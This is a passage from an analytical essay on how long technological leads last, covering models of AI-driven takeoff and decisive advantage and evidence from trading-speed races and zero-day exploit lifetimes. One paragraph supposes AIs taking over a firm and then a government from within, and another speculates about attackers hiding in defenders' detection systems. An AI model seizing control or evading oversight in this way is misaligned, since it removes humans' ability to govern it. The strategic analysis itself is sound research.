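A lead of 300 secret ideas over a rival that gains 100 a year lasts three years. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and the same lead lasts less than four months, even though the leader has not slowed down and nobody has stolen its ideas. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

The clock-time lead does hold steady if every project hoards everything. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. Suppose two projects each double their stock of ideas every year, and the leader has 800 while its rival has 100. The rival needs three doublings, and so three years, to reach 800. By then the leader has 6,400. The gap has grown from 700 ideas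 to 5,600, and the rival is still three years behind. (The simple division D/v does not work here, because the rival's own pace rises while it catches up.)

Real projects get most of their ideas from elsewhere. Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public knowledge. After a tenfold speed-up in progress, a leader with 300 secret ideas would gain 900 public ideas and 100 of its own in a year. A rival with a slightly smaller laboratory might gain the same 900 and find 90 more. The lead would grow from 300 ideas to 310, but the rival could cover that distance in 0.31 years.

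Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a period of faster progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thinks that faster progress reduces the lead needed for dominance, but he no longer claims that a leader has a reasonable chance of keeping a lead that long. He came to see a strong automatic force against dominance wherever many projects share in the progress.

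### Replies to the correction

One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". His premise already implies it, because he assumes that the required lead time falls by the same factor that progress speeds up. If dominating takes a 30-year lead when the world gains 100 ideas a year, it takes a 3-year lead at 1,000 ideas a year and a 0.3-year lead at 10,000. In each case the required lead is 3,000 ideas.

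Seen this way, the speed-up itself neither helps nor harms the leader, because its 300 secret ideas are a tenth of what it needs both before and after. Whether it can add the other 2,700 depends on how much progress is still to come and how much of it the leader keeps secret. In the example with 90 per cent public ideas, the leader extends its lead by only 10 ideas for every 1,000 it gains, so adding 2,700 would take 270 years at the tenfold pace or 27 years at the hundredfold pace.

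The result changes a good deal if one firm does a large part of the research. Kokotajlo thinks that a corporation with 30 per cent of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Suppose that out of every 1,000 ideas the leader gains, 300 are its own secrets, while its nearest rival gets the 700 public ones and finds 100 more. The lead then grows by 200 ideas for every 1,000 the leader gains. Adding the missing 2,700 ideas to the lead would take 13.5 years at the tenfold pace but only about 16 months at the hundredfold pace. With these invented figures, Kokotajlo's 30 per cent is enough only if progress is near the top of his range.

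Counting ideas also treats them all as equally useful. In the same discussion, a participant pointed out that new lines of research tend to start with a burst of easy discoveries and then level off. A project might therefore gain an overwhelming lead in one important ability while remaining ordinary in others. Software is particularly suited to this because turning an idea into a working ability takes so little effort, although the participant thought a strategic threat must eventually involve more than software.

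#### Whether copying speeds up too

Another objection to the correction is that leaks and spying might not speed up along with research. Kokotajlo had assumed in 2019 that they would not, because spies would still be humans working their way into human institutions. Suppose a rival steals all of the leader's secrets once every two years. A leader that makes 30 secret discoveries a year can get at most 60 ideas ahead. If research becomes ten times faster and theft does not, the leader can get 600 ahead. The rival's pace also rises, from 100 to 1,000 ideas a year, so the longest possible lead is 0.6 years in both cases. Slow theft thus keeps the lead in calendar time from shrinking and makes the lead in capability ten times larger. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but did not know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinkage.

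Commenting online in 2025 on Tom Davidson's article *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he took a firmer position. If one country's economy ran at 100 times the normal pace, he argued, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take its products apart and learn how to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. He added that spying would become harder once AIs did the research, because few or no humans would know the secrets. Davidson saw no reason why copying should speed up less than invention, since copiers have the same AI help and start with more clues.

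Kokotajlo and Davidson had different rivals in mind. Kokotajlo was thinking of human engineers, or of AIs well behind the leader's, and he accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if other countries had equally good AI. Davidson estimated that a six-month lag during a very rapid software takeoff might be equivalent to the leader having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. He agreed that this could make copying too slow. But he thought software progress would eventually run out, and laggards would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots still took many years to build, the laggards would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the leader to control more than half of the useful economy by that point.

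#### Major powers and firms

Christiano is less sceptical than people who cite him sometimes suggest. He wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. His doubts were about smaller entities, such as companies. A firm that sells its technology earns money to develop more, so a firm that keeps all its technology to itself should fall behind competitors that sell theirs. Investors can cover the losses for a few years in an ordinary economy, but in one that grows extremely fast, an investor who was rich a year ago may no longer be able to afford the research.

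Kokotajlo answered that a firm need not fight a state because it could take over the government from within. It could use technology to improve its lobbying and activism, perhaps with some illegal help. He usually imagines that AIs the firm built or bought have already taken over the firm. Taking over the government from within would require less force, but it wouldn't obviously solve the problem of time. Legislatures and elections follow human timetables, so a firm that is a few months ahead would have to persuade people very quickly or use its early influence to hold back its competitors.

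### Leads that reinforce themselves

So far, faster progress has meant that everyone speeds up together. A leader might instead speed up because it is ahead. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that AGI would let an economy turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth rates would then rise as the economy grew. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. His illustration uses a hyperbolic formula, in which Y₀ is initial output, t is time and k is a constant:

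Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Under this formula, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose two countries that do not trade have outputs of 60 and 40, and the larger one initially grows by 1 per cent a year. After 50 years their outputs are 120 and 60. After 90 years they are 600 and 100, and after 99 years 6,000 and about 118. The leader's share has risen from 60 per cent to 98 per cent, even though the smaller country still reaches each level of output exactly 50 years after the larger one. The formula gives infinite output in year 100, so growth must slow before then, and once the leader reaches the limits of technology the follower can close the gap. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming the energy and materials of the solar system first.

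Trade weakens the argument that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States has 25 per cent of world output and the countries producing the other 75 per cent trade among themselves, they will outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or alliance needs more than half of world output, which he considers plausible for the United States after it develops AGI. He thinks a more serious objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories, where the new machines would be built, are outside the United States. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

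Davidson considers a company that has a nine-month monopoly on the best AI and has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, such as robots and factories. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end of the monopoly, more than the rest of the world has. If it doubles once a year, which was Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI, it reaches only about $1.7 trillion. He later judged the faster rate more plausible for a company whose AI had already improved greatly through software.

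A more general treatment comes from Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He models a leading and a following bloc, and asks when a temporary lead fades and when it feeds on itself. In the simplest case, chips are plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. There are two gaps to follow, one in the quality of AI and one in how widely the economy uses it, both on a logarithmic scale:

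yearly change in quality gap = −a × quality gap + b × use gap

yearly change in use gap = c × quality gap − d × use gap

Here a stands for the follower's copying and catching up in quality, and d for the forces that even out use, such as saturated markets. The leader learns from wide use at rate b, and better AI encourages wider use at rate c. If a and d are positive, the lead grows without limit when

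b × c > a × d

Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. The leader's AI need not improve itself for the loop to work.

If b is 0.1, d is 0.2 and a is 0.14 (which would halve an isolated quality gap in about five years), the lead fades when c is below 0.28 and grows when c is above it. Growth above that threshold can still be slow. If c is 0.4, the gaps eventually grow by about 3 per cent a year, so a leader with one and a half times the follower's income would need roughly 75 years to reach a hundredfold advantage, the mark Sytsma uses for an extreme outcome.

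If all four rates in the inequality rise tenfold, both sides rise a hundredfold, so the change doesn't affect whether a lead grows or fades, only how soon, which is ten times sooner. This matches the models of attack and repair. But if learning and adoption speed up tenfold while copying stays at its old pace, a lead that would have faded will grow.

AI that speeds up AI research can make the quality gap widen by itself, which amounts to a negative value of a. Sytsma allows this effect to reach 0.5 a year. He gets this figure by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress matters for technology quality, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals copy and imitate it. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about this last assumption. If only a tenth remained, the figure would be about 0.2, and if rivals copied everything,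 it would be zero.

A chip shortage slows the leader's use of AI, but it can also protect the leader's position. If extra income lets the leader add computing capacity faster than the follower can, the shortage holds the follower back for longer. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the article accompanying the model, acknowledges that the model leaves out alliances and third countries and tracks gaps in income, not military power.

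Beliefs about these mechanisms already influence what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the US government might respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Frelinger and Mueller would rather make US AI systems resilient and prepare to counter new military uses of AI, so that the country could withstand a rival's lead however the technology developed. Sytsma's results give a follower some reason to act quickly, since it gains much more by moving while the gap is small.

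### What each view predicts about software contests

The positions make different predictions about what happens when a whole field speeds up:

| View | Runner-up's lag in months | Leader's margin in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Most progress is shared | Shrinks roughly as fast as progress accelerates | Stays about the same |
| Each competitor hoards its own discoveries | Stays about the same | Grows |
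| Rivals depend on copying, which does not speed up | Stays about the same | Grows between leaks, then drops suddenly |
| The lead feeds on itself strongly enough to outpace copying | Lengthens | Grows faster and faster |

Three of the four views predict a widening margin in ability, so a wider margin cannot settle the dispute. The lag in months is more informative if measured in both slow and fast periods.

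If progress is shared among trading firms, each new speed advantage would last less time than the one before, because suppliers would sell the same equipment to everyone. If leads reinforce themselves, the same firms would stay in front because profits from one generation of equipment would pay for the next. Among AI developers, shared progress implies that followers' lag behind the leader should shrink when the pace of improvement rises, and that published methods and open-weight models should shorten it further.

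Attackers can exploit a software flaw for longer when defenders are slow to install the fix, just as a lead lasts longer when rivals are slow to copy it. If AI speeds up every other step, each day of delay in installing fixes should be worth more to attackers. Christiano's distinction suggests that the intelligence agencies of major powers should hold advantages the longest, because they can be funded by taxes and need not sell what they discover. On Bostrom's reasoning, the most damaging attacks should do most of their lasting harm in the first hours or days, before anyone responds. And if a small group can capture a larger one from within, some holders of an advantage can be expected to use it to delay the response, for instance by blocking updates or hiding in the systems that defenders use to detect them.

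## Trading records and natural experiments in markets

Financial markets provide the most precise measurements of how long a speed advantage lasts. Trading records offer some evidence that progress spreads quickly among competitors and some that leads reinforce themselves. By 2011 a typical chance to profit from an out-of-date price lasted a few thousandths of a second, but firms that earned more than their competitors in one month tended to do so again in the next.

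### How long a price gap stays open

Two of the most heavily traded products in the world track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a future traded in Chicago, and the other is an exchange-traded fund, which investors buy and sell like a company's shares on exchanges around New York. If their prices diverge, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one at little risk.

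Budish and colleagues followed both prices from 2005 to 2011, using the data that exchanges send directly to traders, with times recorded to the millisecond. Over a day, an hour or even a minute, the two prices moved together almost perfectly. But in 2011 the median correlation between their movements was 0.09 over 10 milliseconds and below 0.01 over 1 millisecond, on a scale where 1 means they moved in step and 0 means their movements were unrelated. The exchanges process orders for the two products separately, so one price always moves before the other can follow.

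Just after 1:51 p.m. Chicago time on 9 August 2011, for example, the future jumped by about 2.5 index points while the fund stayed at its old price. Budish and colleagues looked for such gaps, then calculated how long each lasted and what a trader could have earned from it. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, or $4 on a futures contract worth $50 a point.

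There were about a thousand of these opportunities a day, each worth around $300, or roughly $75 million a year altogether. Their number varied a lot over time, mostly because volatile markets produce more price jumps. The gaps had become much shorter, but that alone did not show that competition had almost eliminated the opportunity.

Price records have an important weakness because they show profits somebody could have made, but not who made them, how many others tried, or what any of them had spent on equipment. They also cover only the pairs of products that researchers think to compare. Budish and colleagues guessed that similar trades across all markets were worth billions of dollars a year, but they described this as a back-of-the-envelope extrapolation.

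### Records that include the losers

An exchange's ordinary records list completed trades and the offers that traders post or withdraw. They don't show when a trader tries to buy at an old price and arrives too late, but the exchange sends that trader a rejection message. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used these messages to identify the losers of each race.

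The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, used its legal powers to obtain the messages from the London Stock Exchange. There are about 2.2 billion of them, covering shares in the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015, six years before the study was published. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network recorded when each message arrived, accurate to a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

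In their main analysis, Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race if at least two participants tried to take or withdraw offers in the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, within 500 microseconds of each other. At least one attempt had to succeed and at least one had to fail. A share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Coincidence cannot explain this many races, because if messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come close enough together to look like a race.

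The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. These margins measure the winner's lead, so they are not comparable with the 7 milliseconds for which the American price gap stayed open. In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the losing one but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. The races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a combined 0.043 seconds a day, and about 22 per cent of the day's trading volume took place in them.

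The average race was worth only about half a tick, or roughly £2. (A tick is the smallest amount by which the price can change.) In about a fifth of races, the trade was losing money a second later. Prizes added up to about £60 million a year in Britain. Because prizes were a fairly constant share of trading volume, Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated to all the world's stock markets and estimated a total of about $5 billion a year. The estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages had to be to count as a race. It excludes futures, bonds and currencies, and it assumes that other stock markets resemble London's in the autumn of 2015.

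Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. The same six sent at least 85 per cent of the first losing messages, so most races were contests among them. The most successful firm won 21 per cent of all races and was the first loser in 18 per cent, while the second won 18 per cent and was the first loser in 27 per cent. Firms outside the group had little chance of winning, and no firm inside it could be sure of winning a given race. This fits the equilibrium model of the speed race, in which chance decides which of several equally fast firms wins.

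In the model's original version, fast firms supply all the standing offers, but in London the firms outside the top six had posted 58 per cent of the offers that racers took. Four of the top six specialised in taking offers. In races, they took five pounds' worth from others for every pound's worth that others took from them. Much of the money won in races therefore came from slower firms, which had to charge investors more to cover their losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that a market design without such races would cut investors' trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17 per cent.

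### Whether the fastest firms stay ahead

Swedish regulators hold records that identify each trader and cover a longer period than the nine weeks of messages, which are too short to show whether the same six firms were still winning a year later. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) used these records to follow 16 fast-trading firms in 25 large Swedish shares from January 2010 to December 2014.

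The study measured a firm's speed using cases in which another trader accepted one of the firm's standing offers and the firm then sent an aggressive order of its own in the same share, on the same exchange, within a second. The delay between the two trades shows how fast the firm can react. The study used only the quickest thousandth of these delays each month, because a firm may often have no reason to hurry. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The five fastest firms as a group started at more than 1,280 microseconds but had almost caught up with the leader by 2014.

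Rank still mattered a great deal to earnings. With other characteristics held equal, the estimated revenue from these shares was:

| Firm's speed rank in a given month | Average daily revenue in Swedish kronor |
|---|---|
| Fastest | about 51,000 |
| Second to fifth | about 26,000 |
| Sixth or lower | about 11,000 |

Baron and colleagues found that a firm's reaction time in microseconds had no clear effect on its revenue once they took rank into account. The fastest firms made more money because they captured more trades, and there was no reliable sign that they earned more on each krona they traded.

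Firms that are good at programming may also be good at other things, so speed might not be the cause of their higher revenue. To test this, Baron and colleagues studied two upgrades, in March 2011 and September 2012, when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that keep their computers in its data centre. Around these dates, three firms rose in the speed ranking and four fell. Revenue increased more at the firms that rose, which supports a causal effect, but Baron and colleagues rightly describe the evidence as suggestive because it covers only seven firms.

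Earnings were also fairly persistent. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was, on average, about 0.63 standard deviations above it in the next. From one day to the next, the figure was only about 0.24. A day's revenue contains a lot of luck, much of which averages out over a month, so months can resemble each other more than days do. If firms differed only through advantages that faded at the daily rate, almost nothing would remain after a week and successive months would look unrelated. The higher monthly figure therefore suggests that some differences between firms last considerably longer than a few days.

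This evidence does not establish that one firm stayed fastest for five years, because Baron and colleagues ranked the firms afresh each month and the connection upgrades show that the order could change. Across the industry, revenue stayed about as concentrated as it would be if three or four firms split it equally, with no clear downward trend over the five years. New entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014), an earlier two-year study of the American index future, also found that revenue kept going disproportionately to the top firms.

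A firm can keep its rank among fast traders while the industry's total revenue falls. Revenue from fast trading rose slightly in Sweden between 2010 and 2014, but it appears to have fallen sharply in the United States. *Information Transmission between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2012) cites one analyst's estimate that American revenue fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012 because of stronger competition and lower trading volume. These figures are rough, since other estimates for 2009 went as high as $25 billion. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the steady profit per opportunity in trading between one future and one fund was typical of the whole industry.

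Exchange records also leave out what firms spend. In the equilibrium model, firms spend the entire prize on speed, so the highest earner might be no better off than anyone else. Baron and colleagues checked this against the public accounts of five fast-trading firms, which reported keeping 27 to 65 per cent of their trading revenue as profit. Technology, data and other fixed costs made up only 15 to 30 per cent of their total costs. However, these firms were large and successful enough to publish accounts, and their revenue came from many activities besides races over stale prices. Firms that bought expensive equipment and then failed might have very different accounts.

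### The cable between Chicago and New York

News of a price change in Chicago takes several milliseconds to reach the exchanges in New Jersey that serve New York. Until 2010 it travelled through fibre-optic cables that mostly followed railway lines and made long detours. Spread Networks then laid a much straighter cable through the Appalachian Mountains at an estimated cost of $300 million. The new cable opened in August 2010 and shortened the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish and colleagues cite an observer who thought that no firm trading in both markets could survive without using it.

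The cable soon had faster competitors. Microwaves travel through air about 1.4 times as fast as light travels through glass, and a chain of radio towers can follow a straighter path than a cable. AT&T had operated a microwave relay between New York and Chicago as early as 1949. The main technical obstacle was the delay that radios added at each tower, because manufacturers had designed most commercial models for reliability and capacity.

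Laughlin and colleagues used trading data to find out when messages began to arrive sooner. They took every millisecond in which a trade changed the price of the Chicago future, over 558 trading days from April 2010 to August 2012, and looked at how orders for the matching fund changed in New Jersey during the next 30 milliseconds. The delay before the orders reacted gave them an estimate of the one-way travel time. They combined this with the official licences for microwave links, which are public and list the location of each tower:

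| Route | Approximate one-way time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Fibre routes in April 2010 | 7.25 to 7.95 |
| Spread Networks cable, from August 2010 | 6.65 |
| Fifteen microwave networks with licences or applications by September 2012 | 4.2 to 5.2 |
| Best microwave route they considered practical | 4.03 |
| Limit set by the speed of light | 3.93 |

*Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016) reports that the first microwave network on the route was working by the end of 2010. Laughlin and colleagues saw response times begin to fall again in about March 2011. The cable was therefore the fastest link for roughly four to seven months.

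The cable's high cost gave its owner very little protection, because competitors could build microwave networks instead. These cost about $8 million on average, less than 3 per cent of the cable's estimated price, and saved more time. Kokotajlo's example of the Soviet atomic bomb suggests that the need for physical construction holds back imitators, but it does so only if they have no cheaper way to get the same result. Strictly speaking, the cable and the microwave towers gave an advantage in communication rather than a purely computational one.

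Most of the networks still took more hops than necessary and strayed from the shortest path. Laughlin and colleagues found 7,700 possible routes over existing towers that were all shorter than any in use. They estimated that about another $5 million could bring one of the better networks within 0.1 milliseconds of the limit set by the speed of light. After that, competitors would have almost nothing left to gain on the long-distance part of the route. They put the total cost of the speed improvements, including five years of operation, at more than $500 million.

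From around the start of 2012, some orders in New Jersey matched price changes in Chicago less than 3.93 milliseconds after they happened, too soon for any signal to have arrived. Laughlin and colleagues suggest that programs may have learned to predict the next price change from the pattern of orders in Chicago, or that some firms sent coordinated orders to both places at once. If the programs were predicting prices, firms were already shifting from competing on transmission speed to competing on forecasting. The speed of light does not limit forecasting, and competitors cannot look up the method in a public licence.

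### What happened when it rained

The firms that used microwaves differed from other traders in many ways, so comparing their profits would not isolate the value of the faster link. Weather provided a better test because heavy rain and snow interrupt microwave signals. When they did, firms either stopped trading or switched automatically to fibre. The fastest traders briefly lost their advantage while everything else about them stayed the same. Researchers call this a natural experiment, because an outside event changes one factor much as an experimenter would.

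Shkilko and Sokolov combined records from 83 weather stations between Chicago and New York with trading in 100 exchange-traded funds in 2011 and 2012, when only a small group of firms had access to microwave links. They mainly measured price impact, which is how far the price moves in a trade's favour during the next 15 seconds. A large impact indicates that the trader knew something not yet reflected in the standing offer. During periods of heavy precipitation, which lasted 49 minutes on average, price impact fell by about 7 per cent. Trading costs, volatility and the number of trades also fell.

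The sniping model would predict this, since fast traders had fewer chances to take old offers. The results were similar when Shkilko and Sokolov used only precipitation in Ohio, which all the networks cross and where few financial firms are based. This suggests that the results did not come from bad weather making traders gloomy or slow. Precipitation had no comparable effect on the futures market in Chicago, which makes sense if news mainly travels from that market to the funds.

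The 7 per cent effect is only loosely comparable with the London results, where races accounted for about 31 per cent of all price impact. The markets and methods differ. Rain also removed only the difference between microwave and fibre, so firms on fibre could still race each other to the old offers.

The microwave users lost their exclusive advantage in the winter of 2012–13, when one network operator stopped selling capacity to a few traders and began sending the latest prices over its own network to anyone who paid a modest subscription. Other operators soon copied the offer. In 2013 and 2014, heavy rain no longer had any measurable effect on trading costs or price impact in the funds. Shkilko and Sokolov compared the three months before the change with the three months after it, and again found that price impact, trading costs and volatility fell. Trading volume increased across the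 100 funds, perhaps because investors had time to adjust to lower costs, as they did not during a passing storm. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020), the published version, also reports that the lasting change increased the gains from trade.

As a group, the microwave users kept an advantage for about two years, although each price gap they exploited closed within milliseconds. Competitors knew the technology and almost certainly noticed the advantage, but they struggled to get access because the American communications regulator limited the number of licences on the crowded route. The subscription service let them respond without building anything.

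The operator's motives are less clear. Shkilko and Sokolov cite a theoretical argument that data sellers may do better by restricting access, since a few traders will pay a premium for information that others lack. Perhaps this premium had already shrunk because so many competing networks were open or under construction. If so, the leaders' advantage depended on suppliers who had less and less reason to protect it.

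### Trading signals that others can copy

Some trading advantages come from knowing which shares are likely to rise. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics of companies that academic papers had found to predict returns. They compared how well each characteristic predicted returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the time from then until publication, and the time after publication.

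Average returns were 26 per cent lower in the second period, before publication, and 58 per cent lower in the third, after publication. A signal that originally earned 10 per cent a year would have earned 7.4 per cent in the second period and 4.2 per cent in the third. The first fall is an upper estimate of how much of the original result was a statistical accident, since few outsiders had yet read the paper. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining fall of about 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the signal and traded on it.

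Publication therefore weakened the average signal but did not eliminate it. Returns held up better among shares that were risky or costly to trade, because investors who knew about an opportunity still could not exploit it cheaply. Investors responded to publication much more slowly than traders did in the races between Chicago and New York. Reacting to a price gap requires only a faster message, while an investor who uses a published signal may have to hold unpopular shares for months and risk large losses.

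Academic papers are also a biased sample of trading ideas. A firm with a very profitable signal has a strong reason not to publish it, and firms that have kept their methods secret for decades, such as Renaissance Technologies with its Medallion fund, do not appear in such a study. McLean and Pontiff can therefore estimate how fast an advantage fades once it is public, but not how long the average advantage stays secret.

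Language models have since made it easier to find signals in text. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave ChatGPT news headlines about companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price. The headlines came from after its training data ended, so that data could not have included the returns that followed. Its answers predicted the next day's returns, especially for smaller companies and after bad news. In later versions of the study, returns from trading on its answers fell as the use of language models spread, which would be expected if other investors were acting on the same headlines.

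The decline is suggestive at best, because Lopez-Lira and Tang could not observe which investors used such models or for what. The test period also began in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT became available, so nobody could have earned the first year's profits with it. The strongest early returns therefore reflect how slowly investors reacted to news before they had the tool, rather than how long an early user stayed ahead.

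### Bidding for first place on a blockchain

Firms trading on a stock exchange spend money on cables, towers and programmers so that their orders arrive first. On a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, they can pay directly for an earlier place. Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs programs, including automated exchanges for digital currencies. When two of these exchanges quote different prices, a trading bot can buy on one and sell on the other. But the computer that adds the next batch of transactions to the ledger decides their order, and it has usually placed those with higher fees first.

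For *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2020) monitored the network and recorded what happened when several bots found the same opportunity. Pending transactions were visible, so each bot could see its rivals' bids and respond with a higher one, often within seconds. Suppose a price gap is worth $100. If only one bot notices it, that bot can offer a fee of $1 and keep $99. If an equally capable rival notices it too, the two may raise their bids until the winner pays $90 and keeps $10. Most of the $100 then goes to whoever orders the transactions. Losing bots may also pay a fee for their failed attempts.

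The advantage in this example comes from being the only one to notice the gap, and it ends once a rival places a serious bid. A bot's owner can keep more of the profit by finding opportunities others overlook, or by arranging privately with the people who order transactions so competitors cannot see the bid. The ledger records successful trades and the fees paid on it, so researchers can estimate what the winner kept by subtracting the fees from the trading gains, which they cannot do with stock-exchange data. The estimate leaves out private payments made elsewhere, the cost of developing the bot, and any matching trades its owner made on an ordinary exchange.

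## Measurements of how quickly software flaws are closed

Software flaws stay usable far longer than the price gaps that traders exploit. The records are also less exact, because nobody notes the time when a flaw is discovered. Researchers have measured how long flaws stay secret, which has often been years, and how long they stay unrepaired once they are public. When attackers are known to be using a flaw, users repair most of the affected machines within about a month, but the rest stay vulnerable much longer.

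### How long a secret flaw stays secret

People who hold secret exploits rarely let outsiders count them, but Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, had access to a collection from a group they call BUSBY. It contained more than 200 exploits from the years 2002 to 2016. When the data ended in March 2016, the public still did not know about more than half of the underlying flaws.

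An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average from its discovery until the flaw became public. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart estimated this average with methods that medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5. Ablon and Bogart also write that any given exploit is likely to last between 5.39 and 8.84 years, but at least half of the exploits fell outside that range, so it must describe uncertainty about the average.

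Once someone had found a flaw, building a working exploit took a median of 22 days, or about 1 per cent of the average lifetime. This left the holder plenty of time to use it. Ablon and Bogart found no features, such as the type of flaw or the platform, that predicted a long life, but so few flaws had become public that they could have missed a real difference.

Once a maker stops issuing updates for a product, its remaining flaws are never fixed, even if they become public. Programmers also sometimes remove a flaw without noticing it when they rewrite code. An exploit for that flaw then fails against the newest version of the program but still works against older ones.

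Logan Brown, head of the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, gave estimates well below the 6.9-year figure. He told Motherboard for its article *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience exploits lasted closer to one year on average, and three at most. This may be compatible with the RAND data, in which exploits from outside sellers lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people knew about them from the start.

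The difference matters to someone deciding when to use an exploit. If the risk of exposure is the same every year, an exploit with an average life of L years has a yearly persistence of e^(−1/L), which is 0.87 for a life of 6.9 years and 0.37 for a life of one year. These are close to the two values in Axelrod and Iliev's die-roll example, so only the longer-lived exploit would be worth saving for an important occasion.

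### How often someone else finds the same flaw

In the median year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the flaws in the RAND collection. The share was 0.87 per cent in the median 90-day period and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. An agency that discards exposed flaws every three months will therefore find only a few at each check, while a large share of the exploits held by an agency that never checks may become useless.

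A loss of 5.76 per cent a year corresponds to a persistence of 0.94, which is higher than the 0.87 implied by the average lifetime. Part of the gap is probably because BUSBY's researchers sometimes disclosed flaws they had found, which ended the secrecy without any rediscovery. The yearly rate also varied widely, so the median rate may be lower than the average. The risk was not constant either, since outsiders who found a flaw often did so within the first year.

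Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate of rediscovery in a different kind of record. They examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier version gave rates about 3 percentage points higher for the two browsers, partly because it included duplicates that Google's automatic testing system generated.

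| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | More than 200, held privately | More than 2,600, reported to software makers |
| What counts as overlap | An outsider finds and discloses a flaw in the private collection | Two different parties report the same flaw |
| Main result | 5.76 per cent in the median year | 12.7 per cent of all flaws studied |

The two percentages measure different things. The 12.7 per cent mostly reflects a short period and is not a yearly rate, because a second finder has little reason to report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. People who report flaws to the same company may also search in similar places, especially if it pays rewards. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different kinds of flaws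 and use different methods. Reading code by hand, for instance, often turns up different flaws than automatic testing does.

Rediscoveries can also cluster in time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within a few days of each other. If two teams were each equally likely to find a flaw on any day in a three-year period, their discoveries would fall within three days of each other only about once in 180 times. Something probably drew both to the same code. A flaw that has survived for years may therefore become much riskier to keep when researchers take up a new method or interest.

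Neither study measures how many of the software flaws that a government keeps secret are also held in secret by a hostile government, which is what the government would most like to know. Both studies depend on somebody making the flaw public. Herr and colleagues mention one small piece of evidence, a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Others had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the maker had patched it. This gives a rate of 20 per cent, but Herr and colleagues advise scepticism because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its collection leaked.

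Both datasets also predate AI-assisted searching, which could make rediscovery more common if many searchers use similar tools. The lifetimes from 2002 to 2016 are a useful baseline, but they probably overstate how long a comparable secret would last now.

### Patch survival curves

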